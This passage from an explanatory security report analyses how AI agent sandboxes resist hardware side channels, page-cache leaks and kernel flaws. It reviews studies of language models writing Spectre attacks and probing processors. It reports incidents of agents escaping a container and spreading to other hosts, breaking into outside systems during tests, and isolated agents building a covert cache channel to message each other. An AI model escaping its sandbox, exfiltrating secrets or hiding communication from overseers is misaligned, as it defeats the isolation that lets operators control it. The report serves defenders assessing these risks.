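A model usually runs on AI chips in other servers, which hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The sandbox receives commands and returns results. AWS, for example, says its runtime works with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a customer's agent reaches those over the network. Almost all the processor attacks published since 2018 require the attacker's code to run on the victim's machine. One exception, NetSpectre (Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), reads memory over a network, but it recovers only bits per hour, far too slowly to copy a model. An agent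 whose model runs on other servers therefore has no practical way to read its own weights through these attacks.

A company that runs its own model and the model's code on one server doesn't have this protection. Google Cloud's gVisor sandboxes support graphics processors, and Google lists running AI models among their uses. Its microVMs don't support them. Even on a shared server, the size of the weights would give them some protection. Copying a terabyte at 17 KB/s, the fastest rate in the Linux kernel attacks of 2022 to 2026, would take almost two years.

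Passwords and access tokens are a much easier target because they are short. To keep them out of the sandbox, Anthropic's Cowork leaves them in the computer's own password store, and OpenAI offers a vault. Both methods stop the agent's code from reading them directly, but they stop a side channel only if the store is on another machine. Cowork's store is on the same computer as the agent's virtual machine, behind the same kind of boundary that L1TF Reloaded and VMScape crossed. Neither attack targeted the Apple and Microsoft hypervisors that Cowork uses, so the danger there is theoretical for now.

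### What the makers say about side channels

gVisor's developers are the frankest. They say plainly that they leave hardware side channels to the host, and they advise operators to keep its kernel and firmware up to date. They say this also applies when gVisor uses the processor's virtualisation features, and they warn against assuming that such features make a system safer.

According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the project assigns entries in the public vulnerability database only to problems specific to gVisor. A processor leak that works equally well from an ordinary container wouldn't get an entry. An operator who follows only gVisor's announcements could therefore miss most hardware side-channel flaws, and also needs to follow announcements from the kernel developers and chip makers.

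Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) quote Firecracker's design paper, in which AWS promised customers on the same hardware protection from covert channels, among other risks. They tested this and found that Firecracker adds no defences of its own against processor leaks and relies entirely on the host's and guest's Linux kernels. In their guide for production hosts, Firecracker's developers strongly recommend several settings for machines shared by several customers, including turning off SMT. Some of the attacks that Weissman and colleagues tried still worked with the recommended settings.

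AWS says on its AgentCore page that each session has "completely isolated CPU, memory, and filesystem resources", but it doesn't mention side channels there or explain what isolating the CPU means. It could mean that no other customer uses the same core, as on most of AWS's ordinary virtual machines, or only that each microVM has its own virtual processor.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisor and Linux's system-call filters have all been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had written itself. But the company can only report failures that somebody noticed, and a leak through a side channel might leave no evidence.

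### A leak through the host's file cache

The page cache is the part of memory where a kernel keeps recently read files so that it doesn't have to fetch them from disk again. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, published in July 2026, tests whether this cache can leak one sandbox's activity to another. Operators often start many sandboxes from the same image, a packaged set of programs and files, and the host may keep only one cached copy of each file. In that case, after one sandbox reads a file, others can read it faster.

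Earlier attacks of this kind relied on asking Linux which parts of a file were in memory. Linux has since restricted that request, so the researchers only timed their own reads. In the main experiment, they timed reads of part of a file from one sandbox, both when a second sandbox had just read the same part and when it had not. They took 10,000 measurements for each condition on an Intel desktop computer.

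The difference appeared in Docker, both gVisor modes tested, Kata when it used folders shared with the host, and ordinary QEMU virtual machines with the default cache setting. It disappeared in QEMU when the virtual disk bypassed the host's cache.

A second test gave each Kata microVM a virtual disk instead of shared folders. The table shows how many times longer a read took when the other microVM hadn't already read the data, so 1 means no difference.

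| Software running the microVM | Disk stored as a file that the host caches | The same file, bypassing the cache | Separate physical disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2.6 to 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| QEMU | 1.7 to 1.8 | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 1.03 |
| Firecracker | 1.8 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

The choice of storage mattered far more than the choice of hypervisor. Each figure comes from only 200 measurements, and the researchers treat everything near or below 1 as no signal. That may be slightly too lenient for QEMU's 0.79, which means reads became slower after the other microVM's access. The researchers don't explain this slowdown.

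Cooperating programs could use the cache as a covert channel, sending 478 bits per second between Docker containers without errors and 291 to 357 bits per second between gVisor sandboxes with at most 2% errors. At those rates a megabyte takes between 4.7 and 7.6 hours, compared with 22 seconds for the processor-cache channel on Amazon's cloud. The researchers didn't measure a rate for Kata or Firecracker. Other programs' file activity made the signal clearer, because it slowed uncached reads much more than cached ones.

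The researchers also spied on a website that ran WordPress, a common publishing system, with a MySQL database. They watched which parts of the MySQL program file were in the cache and tried to tell which of six actions, such as a login or a new post, had just taken place. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Sandbox | Correct on the first guess |
|---|---|
| Docker, with administrator rights and direct access to the cache's contents | 99.7% |
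| gVisor without hardware virtualisation, timing only | 97.7% |
| gVisor with hardware virtualisation, timing only | 49.7% |

The last figure averages very uneven results. The method always recognised a logout or a new post but never a new user account. The spy learned only what kind of action had occurred, not what the post or password contained.

The test also made spying easier than it would normally be. The researchers cleared the cache and restarted the website before each action, so only one action at a time left traces. In the gVisor tests, the program that cleared the cache ran in an ordinary container outside gVisor. An agent confined to gVisor would have had to clear the cache from inside, which the researchers didn't try.

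The shared cache belongs to the host's operating system, and an operator can close this channel by changing how sandboxes store files, although the paper presents it as a leak in the processor's design. Bypassing the cache increases disk reads and may put several copies of the same data in memory. A provider that uses the term "block storage" in its documentation hasn't necessarily bypassed the cache. OpenAI uses the term for its containers' files, but the cached files in the microVM test also appeared to the guest as block storage.

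### Turning off SMT, or not sharing the machine

SMT gives the most direct access to a neighbour's data because it lets two programs use the same core at once. Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers, leaves SMT on by default for compatibility. Its developers warn that while SMT is on, software can't fully fix L1TF or the 2019 Intel flaws known as microarchitectural data sampling.

Google Cloud turns SMT off by default on Intel machines that run its gVisor sandboxes and leaves it on for AMD ones, based on how vulnerable each processor is to the 2019 flaws. Researchers have since found a leak within AMD's cores too, so Google may need to reconsider this rule. Google also uses core scheduling to separate these sandboxes. Customers pay for every virtual processor even when SMT is off, so they pay the same for half as many threads. They lose less than half of the computing capacity,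 because a thread runs faster when it has the core to itself.

Turning SMT off doesn't stop leaks through the last-level cache, the page cache or the kernel, or through traces that one program leaves in a branch predictor for the next program on that core. Giving each tenant its own core for as long as its sandbox runs would prevent predictor leaks between tenants, but an agent's sandbox is often idle while the model generates its next action, and an idle core still costs money. Operators of small sandboxes would rather put more virtual machines on a server than it has cores, so tenants have to take turns on the same cores.

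Giving each customer a separate machine removes every leak between customers inside the machine, including undiscovered ones. The cost is easier to justify for a company with hundreds of agents, which can fill a server, but those agents can still spy on each other or pass messages. A machine that runs one agent and holds no credentials leaves almost nothing to read through a side channel. That is excessive for most work, but it may be reasonable for an agent the operator has serious doubts about.

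### Running code without a clock

Another approach is to remove everything a program could use to measure time. In deterministic execution, the same program and input always produce the same result, however long the hardware takes. If nothing the program can observe depends on the state of the caches, it can't learn anything from them.

Blockchains already run small programs deterministically, because every computer in the network has to reach the same answer, and developers have adapted WebAssembly to do this. The program gets no clock, no threads that share memory and no replies whose arrival it could time. An ordinary time limit must also be removed, because it acts as a very coarse clock. Anthropic's code tool, for example, reports when a Python step has run for more than 90 seconds. A deterministic sandbox would have to count instructions instead.

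The usual objection to determinism is that a program can use any remaining randomness as a clock. Cloudflare's frozen clocks failed because programs could still contact outside computers. Sceptics also point to memory errors. Certain access patterns can flip bits stored in memory chips, and a program might be able to estimate elapsed time from how often that happens, though this is conjecture. Supporters of determinism reply that errors are very rare and that error-correcting memory repairs most of them. This addresses random errors fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to errors that a program causes on purpose. The operator would have to show that no source of timing remains, which is much harder than removing the obvious ones.

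Determinism also protects against a program reading timing signals, but not against it sending them. A program without a clock can still keep the machine busy or leave it idle, and another program on the same machine can measure the difference if it has a clock, as in Lampson's example from 1973. Few agents could do their usual work in such a sandbox, because they download packages, run several threads and compile native code. It would suit an agent that only has to calculate something and return an answer.

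### Designs that aim at guarantees

The defences above mostly respond to particular leaks. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues built into the seL4 kernel in 2018, tries to make the operating system separate programs in time as thoroughly as it separates them in memory. It gives each group of programs its own share of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. When a core switches between groups, the kernel clears the small caches and predictors, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch does not leak information.

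The design mainly targets covert channels, so in principle it covers an agent trying to send data out. But it works only if the processor lets software clear or divide every piece of hidden state, and the chips that Ge and colleagues tested didn't fully allow this. Programs running at the same time on different cores can also slow each other's access to memory, which time protection can't prevent without new hardware.

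Leakage contracts start from the chip instead. A processor's manual describes what each instruction does but not what its timing reveals, so a programmer can't know whether a program is safe on next year's model. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes how a manual could include this information. Its example is a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles to do a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The contract for this processor needs only one clause, that every division reveals its divisor. The clause is simple and errs on the safe side by overstating the leak.

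Running a program and writing down everything the contract says it reveals gives a list called a trace. Let T(s) be the trace of a run that starts in state s. The guarantee then has two halves:

- The chip maker shows that if an attacker can tell the runs from states s and t apart, then T(s) ≠ T(t).
- The programmer shows that T(s) = T(t) whenever s and t differ only in their secrets.

Together they imply that the attacker can't learn the secrets. The programmer doesn't need to know how the caches or predictors work, and the chip maker can't add an optimisation that leaks more than the contract allows.

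The chip maker's half is difficult because, as Reineke points out, commercial processor designs are normally secret, so outsiders can't check them. Much of the research uses open designs based on RISC-V, a free instruction set, rather than the Intel and AMD chips that most cloud sandboxes run on.

A contract also helps only programs written to keep a secret. One of Reineke's example programs waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0, which reveals the bit on any processor. So a contract could help a neighbouring program protect its keys from an agent, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deliberately signalling a secret to an accomplice.

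## What AI agents have shown they can do against these boundaries

Human specialists published every processor attack described so far. Two studies from 2026 measured how much of that work language models can do. Neither tested the strongest models of the time, and neither had a model take data from somebody else's process, container or virtual machine.

### Writing known attacks

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write working versions of two old attacks, Spectre variant 1 and the cache attack Prime+Probe. Each model tried first without help and then with uGen, a system that supplies the specialist knowledge the models lacked. The table gives the results of ten attempts each on an AMD processor.

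| Model | Released | Spectre variant 1, unaided | Spectre variant 1, with uGen | Prime+Probe, with uGen | Average cost of a Spectre attempt with uGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 20% | 60% | 70% | $2.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 90% | 70% | $3.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 0% | 70% | 80% | $1.25 |

None of the models wrote a working Prime+Probe attack unaided. With uGen, success rates on Intel and Arm processors were similar to those on AMD. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with Spectre in all ten attempts on Arm. A gap of ten percentage points between models is a difference of one attempt, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

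The researchers' figure of $1.25 for one working example is Qwen3-Coder's average. The attempts behind that average took almost six minutes each according to the detailed results, although the abstract says under four. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a working example costs about $1.80. Neither dollar figure includes the work of building uGen, which required a human expert to correct some of the guidance given to two of the models.

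Without help, the models usually wrote programs that looked right but leaked nothing. They left out a necessary step or put it in the wrong place, and one such mistake is enough to stop the leak. They also judged their own work poorly. In a separate test on the Arm processor, one agent failed all ten attempts and often blamed the processor's protections or background noise when the fault was in its own code.

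Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on Spectre without help and best with it. A model's unaided score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do once someone supplies the missing knowledge.

The test was much easier than stealing data from a real machine. The researchers provided both the vulnerable code and the secret, and a Spectre attempt counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the secret's bytes. A Prime+Probe attempt only had to detect that other code had used the cache. When the researchers changed the vulnerable code in five ways, the success rate for Spectre was between 40% and 80%. A real attacker would also have to find the secret and cope with other programs' activity, which took most of the time in the attack on Google Cloud.

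Dipta and colleagues argue that uGen helps defenders test their own machines without meaningfully improving what attackers can do. That seems fair for these results, since uGen found no new flaws. But they expect malware writers to use language models for such attacks, and the three models they used are well behind those available in December 2026, which would probably do better unaided, though that is a guess until somebody repeats the test.

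### Measuring undocumented processors

An attack that works on one processor often fails on another because the relevant design details differ, and manufacturers rarely publish them. In 2018, Horn had to work out by experiment how Intel's branch predictor worked. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this kind of work. They prepared 26 questions about how a processor predicts, what it stores and how its caches behave, and gave a team of agents access to three RISC-V targets.

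On the XuanTie C910, a commercial chip, the agents answered correctly in 65 of 80 attempts (81.3%) on the 16 questions with known answers. On simulated processors, they answered correctly in 83 of 100 attempts on 20 questions. They also reached conclusions on 23 of 26 questions about a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, but there was no answer key, so their accuracy on that chip is unknown.

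The simulated processors give the best evidence of skill, because the researchers chose their settings and hid them from the agents. The C910's design is public, so the model might have remembered some answers. When the researchers doubled one internal table in a simulated processor from 8 entries to 16, the agents measured both sizes correctly.

A single agent using the same model was right only about 18% of the time on both targets. Organising the agents differently raised the success rate more than fourfold without a better model, but required about four times as much model use. As in uGen, agents also drew conclusions too readily. Without a system of checks on the evidence, they took one timing difference as proof of a feature that was switched off in the simulated processor.

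ProcReverser measures processors but does not build attacks. In all five attempts on the C910, it was wrong about how far the processor runs ahead after an incorrect guess, a distance that matters a good deal for Spectre. Lyu and colleagues have not tried it on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which most clouds use.

Human researchers had already shown that both commercial chips were vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that a team from the CISPA research centre and KU Leuven read Linux kernel memory on the C910 at 338 bytes per second.

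### The search for a new processor flaw found by an agent

A limited search of public reports in early December 2026 found none that credited an AI agent with discovering a new transient-execution flaw. It also found no reports of an incident in which an agent used a processor side channel, or of a test in which one did so outside laboratory exercises like uGen. The search may have missed some.

*New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) credits VUSec's researchers with Branch Target Reuse, published in September. That credit doesn't show how much AI helped them.

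Lyu and colleagues cite two related systems. SCAgent, from 2026, uses language models to look for side channels, but in operating systems rather than in processors. Osiris, from 2021, discovers timing channels automatically by generating and testing instructions. Since conventional software like Osiris could already do part of the search, it would not be very surprising if an agent found a new processor leak.

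SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists a report by the security company Check Point on a hidden way to send data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. It used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and OpenAI had closed it by 20 February 2026. People called it a side channel, but in the terms used here it was a covert channel. It went through network software, so it is not evidence about leaks through the processor.

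### Software flaws at about $1,270 each

Agents have done far more against software than against hardware. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a single run in which agents confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives a figure of roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model.

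According to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws and turned 55% of them into working attacks. They also drafted fixes for humans to review. The cost covers only model use, not the staff who built the system and checked its results.

OpenAI's $1,270 paid for previously unknown ways to take over a real operating system, while the $1.25 in uGen paid for a laboratory demonstration of a leak that has been public since 2018. Because the results are so different, the two figures don't show that hardware attacks are a thousand times cheaper.

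Containers share the host's kernel, so flaws like these could let an agent escape from one, although the container's restrictions would probably block some of them. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, describes a Linux flaw called Copy Fail that an AI system made by the security company Theori found in about an hour. It says sandboxes for AI-written code are among the systems at highest risk if they share the host's kernel, and lists gVisor, Firecracker and Cloudflare Workers as unaffected.

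That ranking doesn't apply to processor leaks. gVisor and Firecracker leave protection against these leaks to the host, and Cloudflare's defences failed to stop them in the 2026 attack on Workers.

Virtual machines have held up better in published tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a flaw that lets a guest corrupt its host's memory, but could not turn that flaw into a working attack.

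Agents have also found flaws below the operating system. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, the open-source project behind most servers' firmware. Firmware is the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. The flaw was an ordinary software bug, but as with processor flaws, the fix is slow to reach working servers and may take months.

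Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old became several times more common. They also found that even before the restricted models of 2026, agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Models that anyone can download later became about as autonomous at finding and confirming flaws. Safeguards at a few large AI companies therefore can't stop attackers from getting this ability.

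### What let agents reach real systems

In 2026, agents also crossed real boundaries that their operators had meant to hold. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July, in an escape rather than a data leak, some of OpenAI's agents got out of a container inside the company's own network. They used an already public Linux kernel flaw to gain full control of the host machine, then moved to others connected to it.

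Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own incidents describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to break through an isolation boundary to get out.

In a separate case in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation. SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks attacks, judged that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, "not the moves it makes". The group emphasised that attackers use stolen credentials to turn a first foothold into a serious breach.

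### Too hard, or not needed?

Agents may have left side channels alone because they are too difficult. The uGen results support this, at least for older models without help. Agents also learn by trying something and seeing whether it worked, which is hard to judge with side channels. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory bugs partly because standard tools can tell real ones from imagined ones. A side-channel attack produces noise both when it fails and when it nearly works, and the agents in uGen often misread that noise.

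The other explanation is that easier routes were open. An agent with an unintended internet connection has no reason to spend hours reading memory a few bytes at a time. An agent that can take over the machine through a known kernel flaw gets everything a leak would have given it and more. The tests have also rewarded things other than hardware leaks. OpenAI's project was a search for ways to gain control, and a container-escape benchmark from March 2026 (arXiv 2603.02277) did not cover hardware.

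The second explanation is more convincing for the incidents. A quicker route was available each time, so they can't show whether the agents were capable of a hardware attack. The direct evidence comes from uGen and ProcReverser, which suggest that agents have partial skill and improve sharply when developers supply knowledge or organise the work better.

If difficulty is the main obstacle to side-channel attacks, it should shrink as models improve. If the main reason is that easier routes exist, side channels will become more attractive as operators close those routes, and projects like OpenAI's are closing them by repairing hundreds of kernel flaws at once. Both explanations could easily be true, in which case the lack of known attacks so far is weak evidence about the next few years.

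A more direct test would put a current model in a fully patched sandbox with no network connection, on a machine the testers own. The testers would plant a secret that the model could reach only through a leak they already know works. The December search found no published test of this kind.

### The problem of testing rediscovery

It is harder to test whether an agent could discover a flaw like Spectre for itself. Papers, explanations and working examples of nearly every known attack have been public for years, and all three models in uGen were trained on data collected well after 2018, so testing a model on an old processor can't settle the question. Carlini and colleagues say that with known flaws it is difficult to tell a new ability from a remembered solution, which was one of their main reasons for testing Mythos Preview on software bugs that nobody had reported.

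The models in uGen had presumably read a great deal about Spectre, but they still couldn't reliably write a working version of the attack from memory alone.

Software tests have been fairer. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, gave seven publicly available models a critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that was absent from their training data. *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models could not find the flaw in May, but could find it for $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint has a commercial interest in the result, and one flaw is a small sample. But the same test design would work for processors, and such rapid change is a reason not to rely on hardware results from models released in 2024 and 2025.

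The hidden settings in ProcReverser are the closest equivalent for hardware so far, though they test measurement rather than discovery. Chip designers could go further and plant an unpublished flaw in a simulated processor. They could also test a model on a real flaw after researchers report it but before it becomes public. For example, a model whose training ended before July 2026 could not have read about Branch Target Reuse if the testers kept the model off the internet.

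Even then, the model would start from the general idea of transient execution and search for a variation on it. Human researchers found Training Solo and Branch Target Reuse the same way, by extending an idea from 2018. An agent could be dangerous without reinventing Spectre from nothing, even if some people wouldn't count a variation as real discovery.

The distinction matters more on a fully updated server, where an agent would probably have to find a new attack. On a server that has missed its updates, an agent that can adapt a published attack doesn't need to discover a new one.

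## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all nine cases below, the attacker ran code on the victim's machine and read data through a resource they shared, while the boundary between them still blocked direct access. Getting valuable data took from seconds to more than half a day.

| Case | Boundary crossed | What the two sides shared | Leak rate | Time to a useful secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
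| Meltdown, 2018 | Program to kernel | Page tables that listed the kernel, and caches | 3.2 KB/s from uncached memory, up to 582 KB/s from cache | Not measured |
| Spectre variant 2, 2018 | Virtual machine to host kernel | Branch predictor and caches | About 1,500 bytes/s | 10 to 30 minutes of setup, then reading |
| iLeakage, 2023 | Website to website in Safari | One process | 23 to 35 bits/s | 4 to 6 seconds for a 16-character password in a known place |
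| Cloud Run cache attack, 2024 | Container to container | Records of what each core's caches hold | About 200 bits/s | 19 seconds for most bits of the one-time signing secrets |
| Native Branch History Injection, 2024 | Program to kernel | Branch history | 3.5 kB/s | 1 minute for the root password hash |
| L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | Virtual machine to virtual machine | A core's smallest cache, and the host kernel's map of all memory | About 1 byte/s | 14.2 hours for a web server's private key |
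| VMScape, 2025 | Virtual machine to host program | Branch predictor | 32 bytes/s | About 18 minutes for a disk-encryption key |
| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | Customer to customer | One process | Up to 12 bits/s | 7 minutes for a 256-bit key, including a search |
| Branch Target Reuse, 2026 | Program to kernel | Predictions left over from deleted kernel code | 8 bytes/s | 3 to 5 minutes for the root password hash |

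The times for iLeakage and Cloudflare are calculations that assume the attacker reads every bit correctly the first time. The Cloud Run attack did not produce a complete key.

| Case | Access the attacker needed | Main repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | An ordinary program | Separate kernel page tables | 1.1% to 2.6% slower at a busy database's rate of kernel calls |
| Spectre variant 2 | Full control of a guest | Retpolines and new predictor controls | A few percent to a factor of four or more for the controls |
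| iLeakage | A web page that the victim opens | A new process for each page opened this way | No figure from Apple; Chrome's site isolation used 12% more memory |
| Cloud Run cache attack | A rented container on the victim's machine | Up-to-date, constant-time encryption code | Slower encryption |
| Native Branch History Injection | An ordinary program | Clearing or isolating the branch history | Enough slowdown that developers had put it off |
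| L1TF Reloaded | Full control of a guest on the victim's machine | A patch to the vulnerable code, and keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's page tables | Low according to the researchers, though Linux developers are still working on the slowdown |
| VMScape | A rented virtual machine | Clearing the predictor before QEMU runs | About 1% typically, 12.5% in the worst network test |
| Cloudflare Workers | A customer account | The V8 sandbox and memory protection keys | Changes to V8 that Cloudflare had to fund |
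| Branch Target Reuse | An ordinary program that can install a filter | Clearing the predictor when a new filter reuses old memory | Enough slowdown that the kernel avoids it where it can |

Virtual machines have long been vulnerable too. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) reports that at least one attack had already crossed each of the boundaries it lists, including those between two virtual machines and between a virtual machine and its hypervisor. The later cases mostly tested whether the fixes worked.

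Leaks across stronger boundaries were not always slower. Horn's 2018 attack from a virtual machine read about 1,500 bytes per second, while Branch Target Reuse, which started from an ordinary program, read 8 bytes per second.

The cases also differ in what the victim has to do. A Meltdown victim only needed to have data in memory. A Spectre victim has to run code that an attacker can misdirect, and the victim on Cloud Run had to use its key while the attacker watched.

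### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy data is its size divided by the leak rate. The table below uses the rates of Branch Target Reuse, VMScape and the fastest of the 2022 to 2026 attacks on the Linux kernel.

| What the attacker copies | At 8 bytes/s | At 32 bytes/s | At 17 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte encryption key | 4 seconds | 1 second | 2 milliseconds |
| 1 MB of documents | 35 hours | 9 hours | 1 minute |
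| A 1 GB database | 4 years | 1 year | 16 hours |
| 1 TB of model weights | About 4,000 years | About 1,000 years | Almost 2 years |

At 8 bytes per second, for example, a terabyte takes 10¹² ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,960 years.

The leak rate matters most for data of intermediate size, such as documents and databases. A key leaks within seconds even at the slowest rate, while a terabyte of weights takes years even at the fastest. A defence that makes a leak ten times slower may therefore protect a customer database without protecting the password to it.

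For a small secret, most of the time goes on finding it. A more complete formula is

T = S + (F + K) / R

where S is the time spent on preparation, F is the number of bytes the attacker reads while searching, K is the size of the secret, and R is the leak rate. For a terabyte of weights, K is so large that nothing else but the rate matters. For a key, S and F matter much more than K.

L1TF Reloaded is the best-documented example. Hertogh and colleagues report that reading the key took only 3% of the attack's time on Google Cloud. At 1 byte per second, they could read at most 9,400 bytes in the 2.6 hours they spent finding the virtual machine. The host had about 825 GB of memory, so they found the machine by reading no more than one byte in every 88 million.

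Even the 3% was longer than the simple formula predicts. Reading the two prime numbers, which total 256 bytes, should have taken a little over four minutes, but it took about 24 minutes because the researchers had to repeat unreliable readings. They could recognise a correct result by checking that the number was prime. Only about one number in 710 of that size is prime, so a misread number would rarely pass.

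VMScape and Branch Target Reuse followed the same pattern. Reading a password hash of about 100 characters at 8 bytes per second takes 13 seconds, but Branch Target Reuse took three to five minutes in total.

A published leak rate is therefore a poor measure of an attack's danger. L1TF Reloaded had the lowest rate in the table, yet it extracted a private key from another virtual machine in a commercial cloud. The total time and the share of attempts that succeed are better measures for operators. TONTOU found the password file in five of ten attempts, so an attacker would need two attempts on average.

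The total time an attack takes also affects how much protection a short-lived password or token gives. If a token expires after an hour, an attacker who needs 14 hours to find it will usually be too late. But if the program stores each new token in the same place, the attacker can search once and then read each replacement in seconds or minutes. Expiry works better if the program also restarts regularly, because a restart normally moves its data to a different place in memory.

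### When a leak becomes an escape

None of the nine attacks by itself lets the attacker act outside the boundary. Leaked data could lead to that in two main ways.

The more direct way is to steal a credential that works elsewhere. A web server's private key lets a thief impersonate the website from any computer that can intercept its traffic. A login token, like the one Schwarzl and colleagues took from a test Worker at Cloudflare, works until it expires, wherever the service accepts it. A password hash or a disk key is less useful on its own.

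The other way is to leak a memory address that makes a separate software bug usable. Some bugs let an attacker overwrite a small part of the kernel's memory, but the attacker has to know which address to overwrite, and a wrong guess usually crashes the machine. Operating systems make this harder by loading the kernel at a random location each time the computer starts. A side channel can reveal that location even if it can't be used to read any secrets. *Occupy+Probe*, for example, describes an attack that extracts enough information about the kernel's branch predictor entries to defeat the randomisation.

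Hertogh and colleagues note that even the host data they read on Amazon's machines could help an attacker who also had a hypervisor bug, for example to find what to corrupt or get past the kernel's tampering checks.

The recorded escapes from virtual machines came from software bugs of this kind. *From Hypervisor to Container* gives two examples from QEMU, one in its simulated graphics card and one in a simulated network card. In both, a guest could write past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

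Kernel bugs are becoming easier to find. OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1,000 Linux kernel security issues, and Fadilpašić (2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of them publicly. This doesn't necessarily make side channels more useful to attackers, because some kernel bugs give full control without a leaked address. A leaked address helps most when the remaining bugs are hard to exploit without one, which is more likely on a well-maintained machine.

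Rowhammer is a hardware fault that changes memory instead of revealing it, so it can lead to an escape without a separate software bug. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. If a flipped bit is in a page table, the attacker may gain direct access to memory that belongs to someone else. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to read encryption keys and a language model's weights from an NVIDIA graphics card before taking full control of the host. The calculation showing that weights are protected from a slow leak doesn't apply to such an attack. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) took control of the host with error correction on. The preparation took about four days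 and the attack itself under two minutes. It worked on an older card, the RTX A6000, but the newer cards tested showed no flipped bits. Unlike most side-channel attacks, Rowhammer can leave visible signs, such as crashes and a rise in the card's count of memory errors.

### Discovering, adapting and running an attack

The skill an attacker needs depends on whether they must discover a flaw, adapt a known attack to a new system, or run a published attack.

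Finding new attacks still requires rare expertise. Three university groups found all six of the Linux kernel attacks made public between 2022 and 2026, and their members had spent years studying how processors make predictions. Automated testing can now do some of this work. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes 304 rounds of automated tests that found new leaks on AMD processors, including one that let a virtual machine read another's memory. The tests also found a flaw that AMD had said in a white paper its processors did not have. They took 88 machine-days, or about seven hours per round, so a company with 88 spare machines could repeat them in a day.

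However, experts had to design those tests and work out what the results meant. They still didn't know the cause of one of the leaks when they wrote the paper. Automation has made the search faster, but it still requires people who understand processors.

Adapting an attack takes less originality but a lot of patient work. Hertogh and colleagues had a working attack on their own server before they tried it on Google's and Amazon's clouds, where some of the hypervisor's data was thousands of bytes away from where they expected it.

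Attackers can also reuse old ideas on new types of processor. SC Media reports that commercial RISC-V chips were vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre, and that the software defences built for other processors don't carry over directly. The researchers who found this say RISC-V faces well-developed attacks without the years of fixes that other processors have accumulated.

A victim's choice of hardware can make an attack easier to adapt. Cloudflare uses very similar AMD servers throughout its network, which simplifies maintenance, but Schwarzl and colleagues note that an attack prepared on one machine will probably work on the others without changes.

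Someone running a published attack on a vulnerable machine mainly needs access, co-location and time. Google and Amazon each reproduced L1TF Reloaded using the researchers' published materials. Their engineers were experienced, so this doesn't prove that anyone could do it, but they didn't have to repeat months of research. Some attacks also require very little access, such as TONTOU, which needs only the ability to run code on the machine, without special privileges (The Hacker News, 2026).

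Published attacks mostly fail on an updated machine, so much of its protection comes from how few people can discover a new flaw or adapt an old attack.

AI agents have shown partial skill at adaptation in the laboratory, and in at least one test they have communicated through shared hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, agents in separate microVMs, with no network or shared files, passed messages to each other through the timing of the processor's cache. This was a covert channel between cooperating programs, so the agents didn't have to find a secret in another program's memory or extract it from a program that wasn't cooperating. The test was still much closer to a real sandbox than one that asks a model to write a textbook example of Spectre.

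### Which kinds of defence worked

The defences worked better the less they depended on knowing the attack in advance. They rank roughly in this order, from best to worst: stop sharing, remove secrets from reach, clear shared state, slow the attacker and detect the attack.

Putting the attacker and the victim on different machines would have stopped all nine attacks, but it is the most expensive defence for anyone who needs only a small part of a server. Partial separation is cheaper but protects only the parts it separates. Separate cores, for example, stopped the 2012 cache attack but not the 2015 one, and core scheduling did not stop L1TF Reloaded.

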